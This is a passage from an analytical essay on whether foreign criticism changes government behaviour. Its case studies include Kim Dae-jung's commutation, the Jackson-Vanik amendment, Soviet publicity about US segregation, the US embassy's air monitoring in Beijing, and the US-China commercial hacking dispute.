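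Foreign pressure might persuade leaders to free particular people while weakening public demand for broader change. Chinese authorities arrested feminist activists in March 2015, drawing condemnation from around the world, and released them on bail after about a month. Gruffydd-Jones thinks concern about international relations may have contributed to their release. Less than a year later, American criticism made respondents in the women's rights experiment less interested in reform.

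The same gap between opinion and conduct limits what the American climate experiment can show. Even if citizens react the same way to allies and non-allies, a government may yield more to allies because it needs their trade or military cooperation. The experiment can therefore cast doubt on the idea that allies succeed by persuading the public, but it provides little evidence about whether they succeed by pressuring leaders.

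Another limitation is that most respondents answer within minutes of reading the criticism, so brief annoyance would look the same as a lasting change of mind. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* instead uses a real event, President Obama's 2011 meeting with the exiled Tibetan leader. The meeting increased the Chinese public's belief that their country was democratic. This suggests that foreign pressure can produce a backlash outside a survey experiment, although meeting a dissident leader differs from explicitly and publicly demanding reform.

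### When the state controls the news

Governments that control the press can decide which foreign critics their citizens hear. Gruffydd-Jones examined 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of them. The newspaper was more than twice as likely to report American pressure as pressure from other Western sources. Pressure from outside the West was about 9 percent as likely to appear as American pressure, after accounting for whether the *New York Times* had covered it.

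In 2008, Chinese state media attacked President Sarkozy of France for suggesting he might stay away from the Beijing Olympics. They ignored Polish leaders, who had threatened a boycott first. After deadly violence in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in 2009, Turkish ministers accused China of genocide, but state media did not report that either.

The *People's Daily* also reported far more American pressure in the four weeks after an incident between the two countries, and less after Chinese leaders visited the United States. After American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the paper publicized a congressional resolution about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, a subject Chinese media rarely mention. It presented the resolution and the bombing as part of the same campaign against China.

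The party was much less willing to publicize details. Only 0.4 percent of criticism of specific abuses, such as the torture of a particular person, appeared in the *People's Daily*. Its readers would have learned that the United States attacked China's human rights record in general, but little about what the government had done to particular people. Roughly this kind of message caused a backlash in the women's rights experiment.

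Censorship makes the critic's identity more important than survey experiments suggest. When researchers show equal numbers of people criticism from the United States and from the African Union, they measure how people react once they have heard it. In China, most people are much more likely to hear the American criticism. Criticism from a friendly country could be persuasive and still not change public opinion because the government keeps it out of the news.

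Publicizing a rival's criticism is still risky for Beijing. ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* argues that the government works hard to suppress foreign condemnation because it wants citizens to believe the rest of the world accepts its rule. This is compatible with the newspaper evidence if officials hide criticism that could damage them and promote criticism they can blame on American hostility.

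Officials may also misjudge what people will conclude from the news. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, found that Chinese propaganda about racial discrimination in the United States improved the Chinese government's standing, as intended, but also made Chinese respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of their own country's record.

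## Cold War cases of pressure from allies and rivals

Unlike survey experiments, diplomatic archives show how governments responded to foreign criticism over months or years, and sometimes what officials told one another while deciding. But the critics weren't randomly assigned, so every historical case has more than one possible explanation.

Three cases from the Cold War allow a rough comparison. The United States asked South Korea, an ally, to spare a condemned politician, and demanded that the Soviet Union, its main rival, let Jews emigrate. The Soviet Union publicized racial segregation in the United States while Americans were fighting over whether to end it.

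### South Korea spares Kim Dae-jung

Kim Dae-jung came close to winning South Korea's presidency in 1971 and became the country's best-known dissident. General Chun Doo-hwan led a coup in December 1979, and soldiers arrested Kim in May 1980 as Chun tightened his hold on power. An uprising then broke out in Kwangju, and the army crushed it. Prosecutors tried to blame Kim for the uprising, although he was already in custody when it began. A military court sentenced him to death on September 17.

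American officials publicly called the charges "far-fetched", according to the United States Information Service's *United States Government Statement on the Events in Kwangju, Republic of Korea* (1989). After the sentence, they worked mainly in private. On November 18, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Chun's chief aide that Washington had kept its pressure private out of deference to the Korean courts. The aide said he appreciated this and that the army was pressing Chun hard to carry out the execution, according to the National Security Council's *Summary of Dr Brzezinski's Meeting with Kim Kyong Won* (1980).

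Chun's predecessor, Park Chung-hee, had asked for such discretion before. *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?* (Wampler, 2017) describes an October 1979 meeting at which Park told American officials that he could accept "private and informal advice" about his opponents. He warned that public criticism risked a popular backlash against the United States.

Chun later told the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, that he could save Kim more easily if Washington did not criticize the verdict, according to a blog's summary of Gleysteen's memoir (Populargusts, *Park Chung Hee's act of terrorism*, 2010). Secretary of State Edmund Muskie wanted to denounce the sentence anyway. He asked Richard Allen, President-elect Reagan's incoming national security adviser, to join him, but Allen refused.

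Leaders have an interest in asking their critics to be quiet, so Chun's advice doesn't prove that a public denunciation would have doomed Kim. Japan's experience only weakly supports that claim. Prime Minister Zenko Suzuki warned the South Korean ambassador that Japan could not keep cooperating if Kim died. Suzuki had not meant the remarks to become public, and when they did, South Korea's government-controlled newspapers attacked them as interference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Korea, Japan clash over Kim sentence*. But Suzuki had already said on television that Japan would have to cut its aid, according to Papers Past's *Cable Briefs*. The newspaper campaign suggests that Seoul was ready to turn a partner's criticism into a question of national pride, but not that the criticism put Kim in greater danger.

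Private threats had their own weakness. Armacost (1980), in *Harold Brown's Discussion with President Chun*, told the acting secretary of state that most of the possible sanctions would hurt Americans too. Cutting farm credits would endanger a grain and commodity market worth more than $1.1 billion a year. French, German and Japanese companies were ready to replace American suppliers of power plants. Withdrawing troops could damage American interests as much as Korean ones.

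Armacost recommended keeping the threats vague because threatening only modest penalties might tempt nationalistic officers to go ahead, and an administration with six weeks left in office could not impose large ones. South Korea depended heavily on the United States but had reason to doubt that Washington would sacrifice the relationship.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown delivered the warning in Seoul on December 13. Chun replied that the sentence should stand if the court confirmed it. According to Wampler, Brown could not tell whether Chun had decided to execute Kim, was shifting responsibility to the courts, or was posturing for his military audience.

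### What Reagan's advisers offered

Armacost and Holbrooke (1997), in *Kim Dae Jung*, recall receiving intelligence after the November election that the generals now felt free to execute Kim and planned to do so before Reagan's inauguration. They took it to Allen, a member of Reagan's team, late that month. Allen then told Chun that Reagan opposed the execution, and raised the possibility of a visit to Washington, which Chun wanted, if he commuted the sentence. The National Security Archive (2010) says the negotiations lasted until January 2, 1981.

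The two governments announced Chun's visit on January 21, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's invitation to Chun melts chill with S. Korea*. Two days later, the Supreme Court upheld Kim's death sentence. Time's *Chun spares Kim's life* reported that within an hour the cabinet, at Chun's direction, reduced it to life imprisonment.

Armacost and Holbrooke call Chun's trip a state visit. Min (2010), in *White House Saved Kim's Life in 1981*, quotes Allen as insisting that it was only an official visit, without a state dinner. The joint communiqué published by the Reagan Library (1981) also uses the term "official visit". The visit's rank probably mattered less to Chun than the meeting itself, which Allen told Reagan would legitimize Chun's leadership as no other event could. Chae-Jin Lee writes in *Reagan Faces Korea* (2020) that Chun also asked for a public endorsement, but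 Reagan refused.

Chun gave up less than Allen remembered. Allen told Min that he and Reagan found a life sentence unacceptable and that Chun then agreed to exile. But Kim was still serving a life sentence in March 1981, when an amnesty for 5,221 people excluded him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Large amnesty granted by Seoul government*. He did not leave for the United States until 1982. Washington also failed to persuade Chun to restore civilian rule, which would have been a much larger concession than sparing one prisoner.

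South Korea was an American ally throughout, so the alliance can't explain why Chun rebuffed Brown in December but had reached a bargain with Allen by early January. The change of president might explain it, since Carter had lectured South Korea about human rights and tried to withdraw American troops, while Reagan wanted to restore the alliance. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kim Dae Jung*, people in Seoul partly credited Chun's change of mood to letters from senators who had long supported South Korea's defense. This fits the claim that governments listen to friends, but Allen also offered a reward and spoke for an administration about to begin a four-year term.

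Chun may never have intended to kill Kim. NZPA's *Pressure 'will save Kim'* reported that political circles in Seoul were convinced Chun would spare him. Other foreigners were also pressing Chun. Pope John Paul II wrote to him in December asking for clemency, and Chun replied on January 5, according to the Catholic News Agency's *John Paul II's appeal saved future Korean president from death sentence*. The bargain with Allen is still the best-supported explanation for the commutation, because Armacost and Holbrooke knew of plans for an execution and the commutation came so soon after the visit was announced.

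If so, the case provides little evidence about whether shaming by an ally works. The most effective American move was a private deal, and the American side of it included a warm public welcome for a military ruler. According to the National Security Archive, the welcome fed anti-Americanism among South Koreans who were struggling for political reform.

### Jackson-Vanik and the right to leave the Soviet Union

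In August 1972, the Soviet government imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate. It sometimes came to more than ten years' salary, according to The Forward. Many of them were Jews, and their supporters in the United States were well organized. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill that the Soviet Union badly wanted.

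The Jackson-Vanik amendment barred countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate, or charged high exit fees, from US government export credits and guarantees, according to CSCE's *Religious Persecution in USSR, Part 1* (1985), the record of a congressional hearing. It also denied them normal tariff rates. The restrictions could be waived year by year if a country's policy improved. President Ford signed the amendment into law on January 3, 1975.

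The figures below show how many Jews left the Soviet Union. Those through 1975 come from a file in the Reagan Library, and the later ones come from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. Counts can vary widely, according to the Reagan Library file.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Diploma tax begins |
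| 1973 | 34,800 | Congress debates the amendment; Arab-Israeli war in October |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Ford signs it; Moscow repudiates the trade agreement |
| 1976 | More than in 1975 | |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | |

Emigration fell by 62 percent in the two years after 1973, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement rather than accept Congress's terms. This looks like a rival's defiance. Making the demand publicly gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his chief foreign policy adviser, had preferred to raise the issue privately. In October 1974, Jackson announced that Moscow had given assurances about emigration and named 60,000 people a year as his benchmark. The Soviet foreign minister,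 Andrei Gromyko, denied that his government had given any such assurances.

But most of the fall came in 1974, before the amendment became law. The amendment may still have caused it, since Soviet leaders had known about the amendment for more than a year and could have reacted early. The timing also allows two other explanations.

Moscow may have rejected its trade agreement with the United States because the deal was no longer worth much, whatever Congress demanded about emigration. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. At the end of 1974, Congress separately capped new credits from the Export-Import Bank at $300 million over four years, less than 1 percent of that sum.

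The other is a drop in the number of Jews who wanted to go. Emigration depends on two things:

emigrants = people who apply × share who get permission

Suppose 40,000 people apply one year and 25,000 the next, and officials approve 80 percent each year. Emigration falls from 32,000 to 20,000 even though the government is no stricter. The October 1973 war made Israel, the official destination of nearly all these emigrants, look more dangerous. According to the Reagan Library's figures for the mid-1970s, about 37 percent of those who left with Israeli visas settled elsewhere.

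Rising emigration did not mean that the Soviet state had accepted a right to leave. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* describes the number of exit visas growing at the same time as the number of "refuseniks", people whom the authorities would not let go.

### Why emigration rose again

JTA reports that American supporters of the amendment credited it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews. Emigration almost quadrupled between 1975 and 1979. It then fell to 914 in 1986, 98 percent below the peak, according to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. The amendment was in force and unchanged throughout, so it cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall.

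*Jackson-Vanik Agreement* suggests that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade or other benefits from the United States. In 1978 and 1979, it wanted better trade terms and an arms control treaty. After invading Afghanistan, it had little hope of either, so it gained less by letting people go. On this view, the Jackson-Vanik amendment worked only when Moscow could realistically expect a reward. This is hard to distinguish from the simpler view that Moscow used emigration to signal its interest in better relations, and would have done so without the amendment.

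Jewish emigration later rose, reaching 213,042 in 1990, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing controls across Soviet society by the late 1980s and wanted Western cooperation. Historians disagree about how much the amendment contributed. Nativ Education reports that some credit it with drawing the world's attention to Soviet Jews, while others think it held emigration back and weakened American bargaining power.

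The best evidence that public pressure from a rival could change Soviet policy dates from before the amendment passed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, worried that the diploma tax was hurting trade and relations with the United States, according to The Forward. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the tax on March 20, 1973, four days after Jackson introduced his proposal. The government stopped collecting the tax that spring but did not repeal it.

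Moscow could make this concession without announcing that it had given in, and it still stood to gain the trade agreement. By early 1975, Congress had written its demand into law and reduced the reward. The United States was a rival both times, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why Moscow gave way in one year and refused in the other.

### Soviet publicity about American segregation

The Soviet Union had almost no leverage over segregation in the United States. It couldn't withhold arms or aid, and few Americans cared for its approval, but it could publicize the treatment of Black Americans to the rest of the world. The legal historian Mary Dudziak, in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), argues that this publicity gave American officials a national security reason to support reform.

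American diplomats constantly reported home on Soviet propaganda about American racism. In the late 1940s, the embassy in Moscow told Washington that race was one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. Soviet propagandists had little need to invent much of the material, because American newspapers and wire services had already reported the lynchings and segregated schools.

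In December 1952, the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, Black families' challenge to segregated public schools. The department was not a party to the case, but it urged the Supreme Court to see racial discrimination in the context of the struggle between freedom and tyranny. "Racial discrimination furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills," its lawyers wrote. They added that discrimination raised doubts even among friendly nations about America's commitment to democracy.

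The brief also quoted a letter in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson described hostility in foreign newspapers, on foreign radio and at the United Nations. He thought discrimination was endangering American leadership of the democratic world.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against segregated schools in May 1954. The Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, quickly broadcast the news in dozens of languages. American officials could present the ruling as proof that democracy corrected its own faults. They could also describe desegregation as a victory over communism and so avoid looking weak for conceding to a rival.

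### The countries that were watching

The Soviet argument mattered because the two powers were competing for the support of other countries. In the early 1950s the most important included India and Indonesia, whose people had recently thrown off European rule and had their own memories of white supremacy. Indians repeatedly asked Chester Bowles, the American ambassador to India, about race. He told an American audience in 1952 that nothing would help the United States more in Asia than racial harmony at home.

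Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, years after *Brown*, so pressure from their governments can't explain that ruling. Their influence is easier to see in the years that followed. Restaurants along Route 40 in Maryland refused to serve African diplomats driving between Washington and the United Nations in New York. The Kennedy administration apologized, then lobbied the restaurants and the state legislature to end segregation. The complaint came directly from countries whose friendship the United States wanted, and Soviet propagandists could simply repeat it.

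Public opinion in friendly countries sometimes affected individual cases. In 1957 an Alabama court sentenced Jimmy Wilson, a Black farmhand, to death for robbing a white woman of less than two dollars. The foreign press picked up the story the following year, and protests came from Britain, Canada and many other countries. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles alerted Alabama's governor, James Folsom, to the reaction abroad. Folsom commuted the sentence to life imprisonment, so Wilson, like Kim, was spared execution but kept in prison.

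### Did domestic forces matter more?

Critics of Dudziak's argument can point to powerful domestic causes. Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had been winning cases against segregated universities since the 1930s, before the Cold War began. Millions of Black southerners had moved to northern states where they could vote, and both parties wanted their support. Black veterans had come home from a war against Nazi racism unwilling to accept segregation. In *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), the legal historian Michael Klarman treats these long-term changes as the main causes, though he also counts the Cold War as an influence.

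The Court did not mention foreign opinion in its *Brown* ruling. The Justice Department's brief may also have influenced the judges by proposing to let school districts desegregate gradually. Philip Elman, one of its main writers, later considered that proposal the brief's most important contribution. Lawyers who already opposed segregation also had good reason to mention communism, because the argument might persuade people whom an appeal to justice would not.

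The diplomatic records rebut part of this objection. Ambassadors described foreign anger in confidential reports that were not written to persuade a court, so the concern was more than a legal tactic. But the records don't show that the Court would have ruled differently without that concern. Dudziak treats the Cold War as one cause among several, and this modest version of her argument is convincing. Black Americans created the pressure for reform, and foreign attention made ignoring them more damaging to the federal government.

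The Cold War also helped opponents of reform. Southern politicians called the civil rights movement a communist plot, and Soviet sympathy for the movement made the charge easier to believe. The State Department took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had criticized American racism to audiences abroad. The government was trying to silence Americans who supported foreign criticism even as some officials worked to remove its cause.

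Partial compliance could also satisfy concern for the country's image. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred Black children in the South attended school with white children, but American diplomats had already gained much of the benefit of the ruling. Federal officials acted more forcefully when photographs of mobs and police dogs showed people abroad the gap between law and practice, as in Little Rock in 1957 and Birmingham in 1963.

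### Audience, privacy and material pressure

The critics in these cases asked for very different things, so their identity and the presence of outside observers may not fully explain why an ally succeeded, one rival failed, and another rival succeeded. The United States wanted South Korea to spare one man, and wanted the Soviet Union to give up control over who could leave the country. Any government would find the first demand easier to grant.

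Smaller Soviet concessions make a fairer comparison. In 1986, Moscow released the well-known dissident Anatoly Shcharansky but allowed only 914 Jews to leave. An adversary could therefore obtain a famous prisoner's freedom even while its broader demand was failing. South Korea responded similarly to an ally, sparing Kim but refusing to restore civilian rule. The size of the demand predicts these four outcomes better than the critic's identity does.

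Material incentives can explain much of what remains. Chun made concessions when a meeting with Reagan seemed within reach, and Brezhnev made them when trade did. American desegregation shows that a rival can contribute to reform without such incentives, but only because the United States wanted other countries' support in the Cold War.

Privacy seems to help when a concession would look like surrender to the critic. Chun could present the commutation as national reconciliation because he and Allen had kept their bargain secret, and Moscow could quietly stop collecting a tax. Soviet criticism of segregation had to be public because it depended on people in Asia, Africa and Europe hearing it. For the same reason, a critic with no leverage of its own gains little from complaining in private.

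## American criticism of China over air pollution and commercial hacking

In the 2010s, China changed its conduct after American exposure in two disputes. It began publishing measurements of fine particles in its air several years after the US embassy in Beijing did. After American prosecutors charged five of its military officers, it promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The United States was a rival in both disputes, so the theory predicts defiance. Because the Chinese government's internal records remain closed, researchers have to infer its reasons largely from the order of events.

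### A monitor on the embassy roof

In April 2008, before the Beijing Olympics, the American embassy put an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter for Americans in the city. It measured PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometers across, which do more harm than coarser dust. China's official index left them out. Local governments ran the stations that supplied data for that index, and *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found widespread manipulation of the figures.

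On November 19, 2010, the embassy's reading passed 500, the top of the American scale, and its account described the air as "crazy bad". The Chinese index rated the same air "mildly polluted". Hasan and Myllyvirta report in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that programmers had written the American label as a joke and nobody expected it to appear. The embassy soon deleted it. Andrews compared two years of reports in *Beijing’s hazardous blue sky* and found that officials had called the air good or excellent nearly 80 percent of the time, while the embassy's monitor recorded unhealthy levels on more than 80 percent of days. Such a gap could arise without falsified data because the Chinese index left out the worst pollutant.

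By a strict definition, the readings weren't shaming, because the embassy accused nobody and asked for no change in policy. Chinese readers made the criticism themselves when they compared the two sets of numbers.

Few people in China saw the US embassy's air pollution readings directly, because China blocks Twitter. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that the embassy's data helped Beijing households avoid pollution before official monitoring began. The readings mattered because a smaller group reposted them on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and used them to demand better data from their government.

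In the fall of 2011, Chinese environmental groups and activists ran a campaign called "Measuring Air Quality for our Motherland". Pan Shiyi, a famous property developer, polled Weibo users and found overwhelming support for publishing PM2.5 levels. Because Chinese citizens were making the demand in patriotic terms, officials could not easily dismiss it as American hostility. The environment ministry was still divided. *Explaining Environmental Information Disclosure in China* (Wang 2018) reports that a researcher involved in the internal discussions was unsure of the outcome only days before the ministry announced that it would require disclosure.

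### China objects after deciding to measure

The sequence below, most of it from Barwick and colleagues, is important because China's best-known objection came late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | A draft of China's new air standards omits PM2.5 on the grounds that the country is not ready |
| November 2011 | A second draft includes it |
| May 21, 2012 | The ministry issues guidelines for the first group of cities, which must start monitoring by the end of the year |
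| June 5, 2012 | A vice-minister tells foreign embassies to stop publishing their own readings |
| January 12, 2013 | The embassy's index reaches 755 |
| September 2013 | The central government publishes an action plan with targets for reducing PM2.5 |
| November 30, 2014 | Deadline for the last group of cities to start monitoring |

So China had already decided to publish PM2.5 readings when it told the US embassy to stop publishing its own. According to China Daily (2012), Vice-Minister Wu Xiaoqing said that releasing air data was the Chinese government's job and that embassies doing so violated the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations. He also argued that American standards were unfair to a country at China's stage of development, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China to US embassy Stop telling people how bad the air is*.

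Wu called the foreign readings "unrepresentative", according to CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. He had a point, since readings from one rooftop can't represent a whole city. A 2012 commentary in Dialogue Earth also found technical flaws in the hourly readings and denied that the dispute was about saving face. But Wu also claimed that only the Chinese government had the right to publish such readings.

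The United States refused to stop tweeting the air quality readings. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, denied any breach of the convention and said Washington would not object to Chinese embassies measuring the air in the United States, according to AFP's *US won't stop tweeting China air quality readings* (2012). The only explicit demand in the dispute thus came from China, and the United States defied it.

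China then moved faster than it had planned. In March 2012, Wu had promised nationwide monitoring by 2016, according to AFP's *China tells embassies to stop issuing pollution data* (2012). In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Elizabeth Economy doubted that the public would wait that long. The ministry's last deadline was more than a year before the one Wu had promised, and the finished network had over 1,400 stations in 337 cities. The stations sent their readings straight to the ministry, so local officials could not alter them on the way.

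The first stations were due to be running just before the severe smog of January 2013. Wong (2013) reported in *On Scale of 0 to 500, Beijing's Air Quality Tops 'Crazy Bad'* that the embassy's reading of 755 appeared to be its highest since 2008. The *People's Daily* mentioned smog on two days a month in 2012 and sixteen days a month in 2013, although Chinese leaders could have told newspapers to play the problem down. In March 2014, Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on smog".

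The government remained uneasy about the American readings. Wang writes that in 2014 the authorities partly censored a phone app that showed the embassy's data alongside official figures. They had adopted the embassy's practice without accepting its right to take part. This is concession without acknowledgement, in which the target does what the critic wanted, or something close to it, but presents the change as its own policy.

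### How much the embassy's readings changed

The American embassy had been publishing air pollution readings for more than three years before China added PM2.5 to its draft standards. The impact was therefore slower than the ambassador, Gary Locke, suggested in 2013, when he said he had never seen a US government initiative have such an "immediate, dramatic impact in a country".

Barwick and colleagues are more cautious and call the embassy a likely catalyst. Chinese scientists had been pressing officials to regulate PM2.5 since the early 2000s, and a growing middle class wanted cleaner air. The United States had set a PM2.5 standard in 1997, the European Union in 1999 and Japan in 2009, so China would probably have set one eventually.

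Wang adds that the central government had its own reasons to publish environmental data. Disclosure helps Beijing supervise local officials who hide pollution, and makes the government look competent and responsive. The government began experimenting with disclosure around 2000 and issued general rules on open government information in 2007, before the embassy installed its monitor. The American readings probably had more effect on when China began measuring PM2.5 than on whether it did.

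The best evidence that such monitors affect pollution comes from a study of 466 cities in 136 countries. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, used satellite measurements to compare the 50 cities where American embassies installed monitors with the rest. They estimated that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic meter, and that the resulting fall in early deaths was worth $127 million a year in the median city.

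Schoenberger found that local people searched more for information about air quality after a monitor arrived, which fits the idea that public awareness pushed officials to act. The US government also saved money, because it pays diplomats extra to live in polluted cities. Jha and La Nauze found that cleaner air cut these payments by about $34,000 a year at the median embassy, more than three times the cost of its monitor.

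We can't tell from these estimates how much of China's improvement the embassy caused. Average PM2.5 in China exceeded 50 micrograms in the 2000s, so even a reduction of 4 would be at most 8 percent. During the action plan, levels fell by more than 37 percent in the region around Beijing and by 35 percent in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai. The usual effect of an embassy monitor can't explain most of that decline. But if the Beijing monitor helped bring about a national program, it also improved the air in Chinese cities without an American monitor, and comparing the two kinds of city would miss that benefit.

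Jha and La Nauze's data could help test whether the critic's identity matters, because the United States put air-quality monitors in both friendly and unfriendly countries. If governments resist criticism from rivals, pollution should have fallen less in the unfriendly countries.

In March 2025 the State Department stopped sharing readings from all its posts, citing a lack of money. This gave China what Wu had asked for nearly thirteen years earlier, though apparently not because of the request. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, the embassy's monitor had been the only public, independent check on official figures in Beijing.

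### Charges against five Chinese officers

The dispute over hacking began in February 2013, when the American security firm Mandiant publicly accused Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army of stealing from companies for years. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded. President Obama prepared to raise the issue with President Xi Jinping at a summit that June, but Edward Snowden had just begun leaking documents about American surveillance. A Chinese state newspaper later said the leaks showed American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

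American officials replied that all governments spy for security reasons, but that they shouldn't steal secrets to give their companies an advantage. This distinction limited the American demand to one kind of hacking and allowed the United States to condemn China without promising to stop its own spying.

On May 19, 2014, the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), this was the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. China was unlikely to hand the officers over, so the charges served mainly as a detailed public accusation. Beijing denied them, warned that they endangered cooperation, and suspended a cyber working group that the two governments had created the year before. Taken alone, China's official response looks like defiance.

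The United States then added the threat of sanctions to its criticism. In April 2015, Obama authorized sanctions against people and organizations responsible for serious hacking, and by the end of August newspapers reported that officials were preparing measures against Chinese companies. About a week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show the United States was more than "mildly upset". Xi had already sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks. Xi's approaching visit gave both sides a reason to settle, as Chun Doo-hwan's had in 1981.

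On September 25, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

### Intrusions fell before the promise

FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, examined 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries and territories. It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

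FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own customers, so the hackers might simply have become better at hiding. At least one group adopted tools that were harder to detect after a report exposed its old ones. But better hiding is unlikely to account for such a large fall. Suppose FireEye had been detecting 70 of every 100 intrusions, and that better concealment halved this rate to 35 percent. Five detected intrusions would then mean about 14 real ones:

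5 / 0.35 ≈ 14

That would still be a fall of 86 percent. The detection rate would have had to drop from 70 percent to 5 percent for the real number to have stayed at 100.

The agreement can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. The timing fits the indictment much better. NDTV reported that Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, listed embarrassment over the 2013 report and the indictment among several likely causes. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, as sanctions became more likely and Xi prepared to visit. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during the trip. According to MIT Technology Review, some Obama administration officials took the overall decline as proof that their approach had worked.

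Xi also had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. He was centralizing control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, so soldiers who stole secrets on the side were an obvious target. Lawfare published an argument that American exposure of the hacking helped Xi pursue these aims. If so, the United States gave him evidence against people he already wanted to control.

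FireEye credits Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, without saying how much each contributed. Its monthly totals combine all the countries affected. If fear of American sanctions was the main cause, break-ins should have fallen faster in the United States than in countries that had made no threats, such as Switzerland or Denmark. A similar fall everywhere would point to Xi's reforms. There were few cases outside the United States, but separate figures would still be more informative than the combined total.

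### What continued after 2015

In June 2016, private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Yet FireEye had seen 13 China-based groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement. One group collected files about navigation software from an American technology company. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and the promise covers only theft for commercial advantage, so an outsider who doesn't know what happened to the files can't tell whether China broke the promise.

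In March 2018, in the investigation that led to the first tariffs of the trade war, the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking American companies for commercial purposes. That December, the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, with stealing from technology companies and from firms that manage other companies' networks. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publicly supported the accusation, which China denied.

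China may have kept its promise until the trade war removed its reason to, or it may have moved the hacking from the army to a more careful intelligence service. The December 2018 charges favor the second explanation because they describe hacking that continued through the apparent lull, although prosecutors had an interest in presenting the campaign as long and continuous. Even if the prosecutors were right, the army's easily detected mass theft did decline, which gave companies some relief for a time.

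### Public readings and disputed accusations

Chinese activists could use the embassy's readings without endorsing the United States. They could compare the readings with the official index and the gray sky, then ask their own government for better numbers. This may be why the readings did not provoke the backlash that American criticism did in surveys of Chinese internet users.

Few people could check the hacking accusations. FireEye identifies attackers from clues such as the tools they use, the language settings in their software and the hours they work. It acknowledges that it never finds a "smoking gun" and that attackers could plant some of these clues. The Chinese public had to choose between an American company's judgment and its own government's denial. The same problem has returned in disputes over AI models.

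The two policies also affected different people. Many Chinese city dwellers wanted cleaner air, so the government could gain support at home by cleaning it up. The theft of American designs hurt companies abroad and could help Chinese ones, so few people in China had reason to demand an end to it. Washington had to supply the incentive by threatening sanctions. In the inequality introduced earlier, public demand lowered P by making the air policy easier to change, while the threat of sanctions raised R, the value of the relationship at stake.

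This could explain why China's progress on air pollution lasted longer than its restraint on hacking. Relations between the two countries worsened badly after 2018, and China had less to gain by pleasing Washington. China's average PM2.5 level still fell from 41.2 micrograms per cubic metre in 2018 to 31 in 2024, according to figures cited by Hasan and Myllyvirta. By then, American officials were saying that the promise on hacking had failed.

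### Changing course without appearing to yield

China could make both changes without admitting that the United States was right. It introduced PM2.5 monitoring through its own air standards, after a Chinese campaign, and told the US embassy to stop publishing its readings. The hacking agreement bound both governments in the same words, so Xi could sign it without saying that Chinese officers had stolen anything. FCW calls it a rare public acknowledgment of the issue by China, but China acknowledged only that such theft exists. Within two months, China had made a similar promise to Britain and endorsed the rule with the other members of the G20, which made the agreement look less like a concession to Washington.

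In the inequality, these arrangements reduced W, the harm from looking weak. They removed one reason for China to refuse, but they don't explain why it wanted to change. The indictment at first raised W, because it publicly named Chinese officers and left Beijing little choice but to object. Any later effect came through hackers quietly becoming less active while the government kept denying everything.

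Because China never said what its hackers had been doing, the hacking agreement listed no operations to end and set no baseline for measuring progress. Beijing could also use the word "knowingly" in the agreement to blame private hackers. Air monitoring involved no admission either, but it produced hourly figures that people could compare with the embassy's readings for as long as the United States published them.

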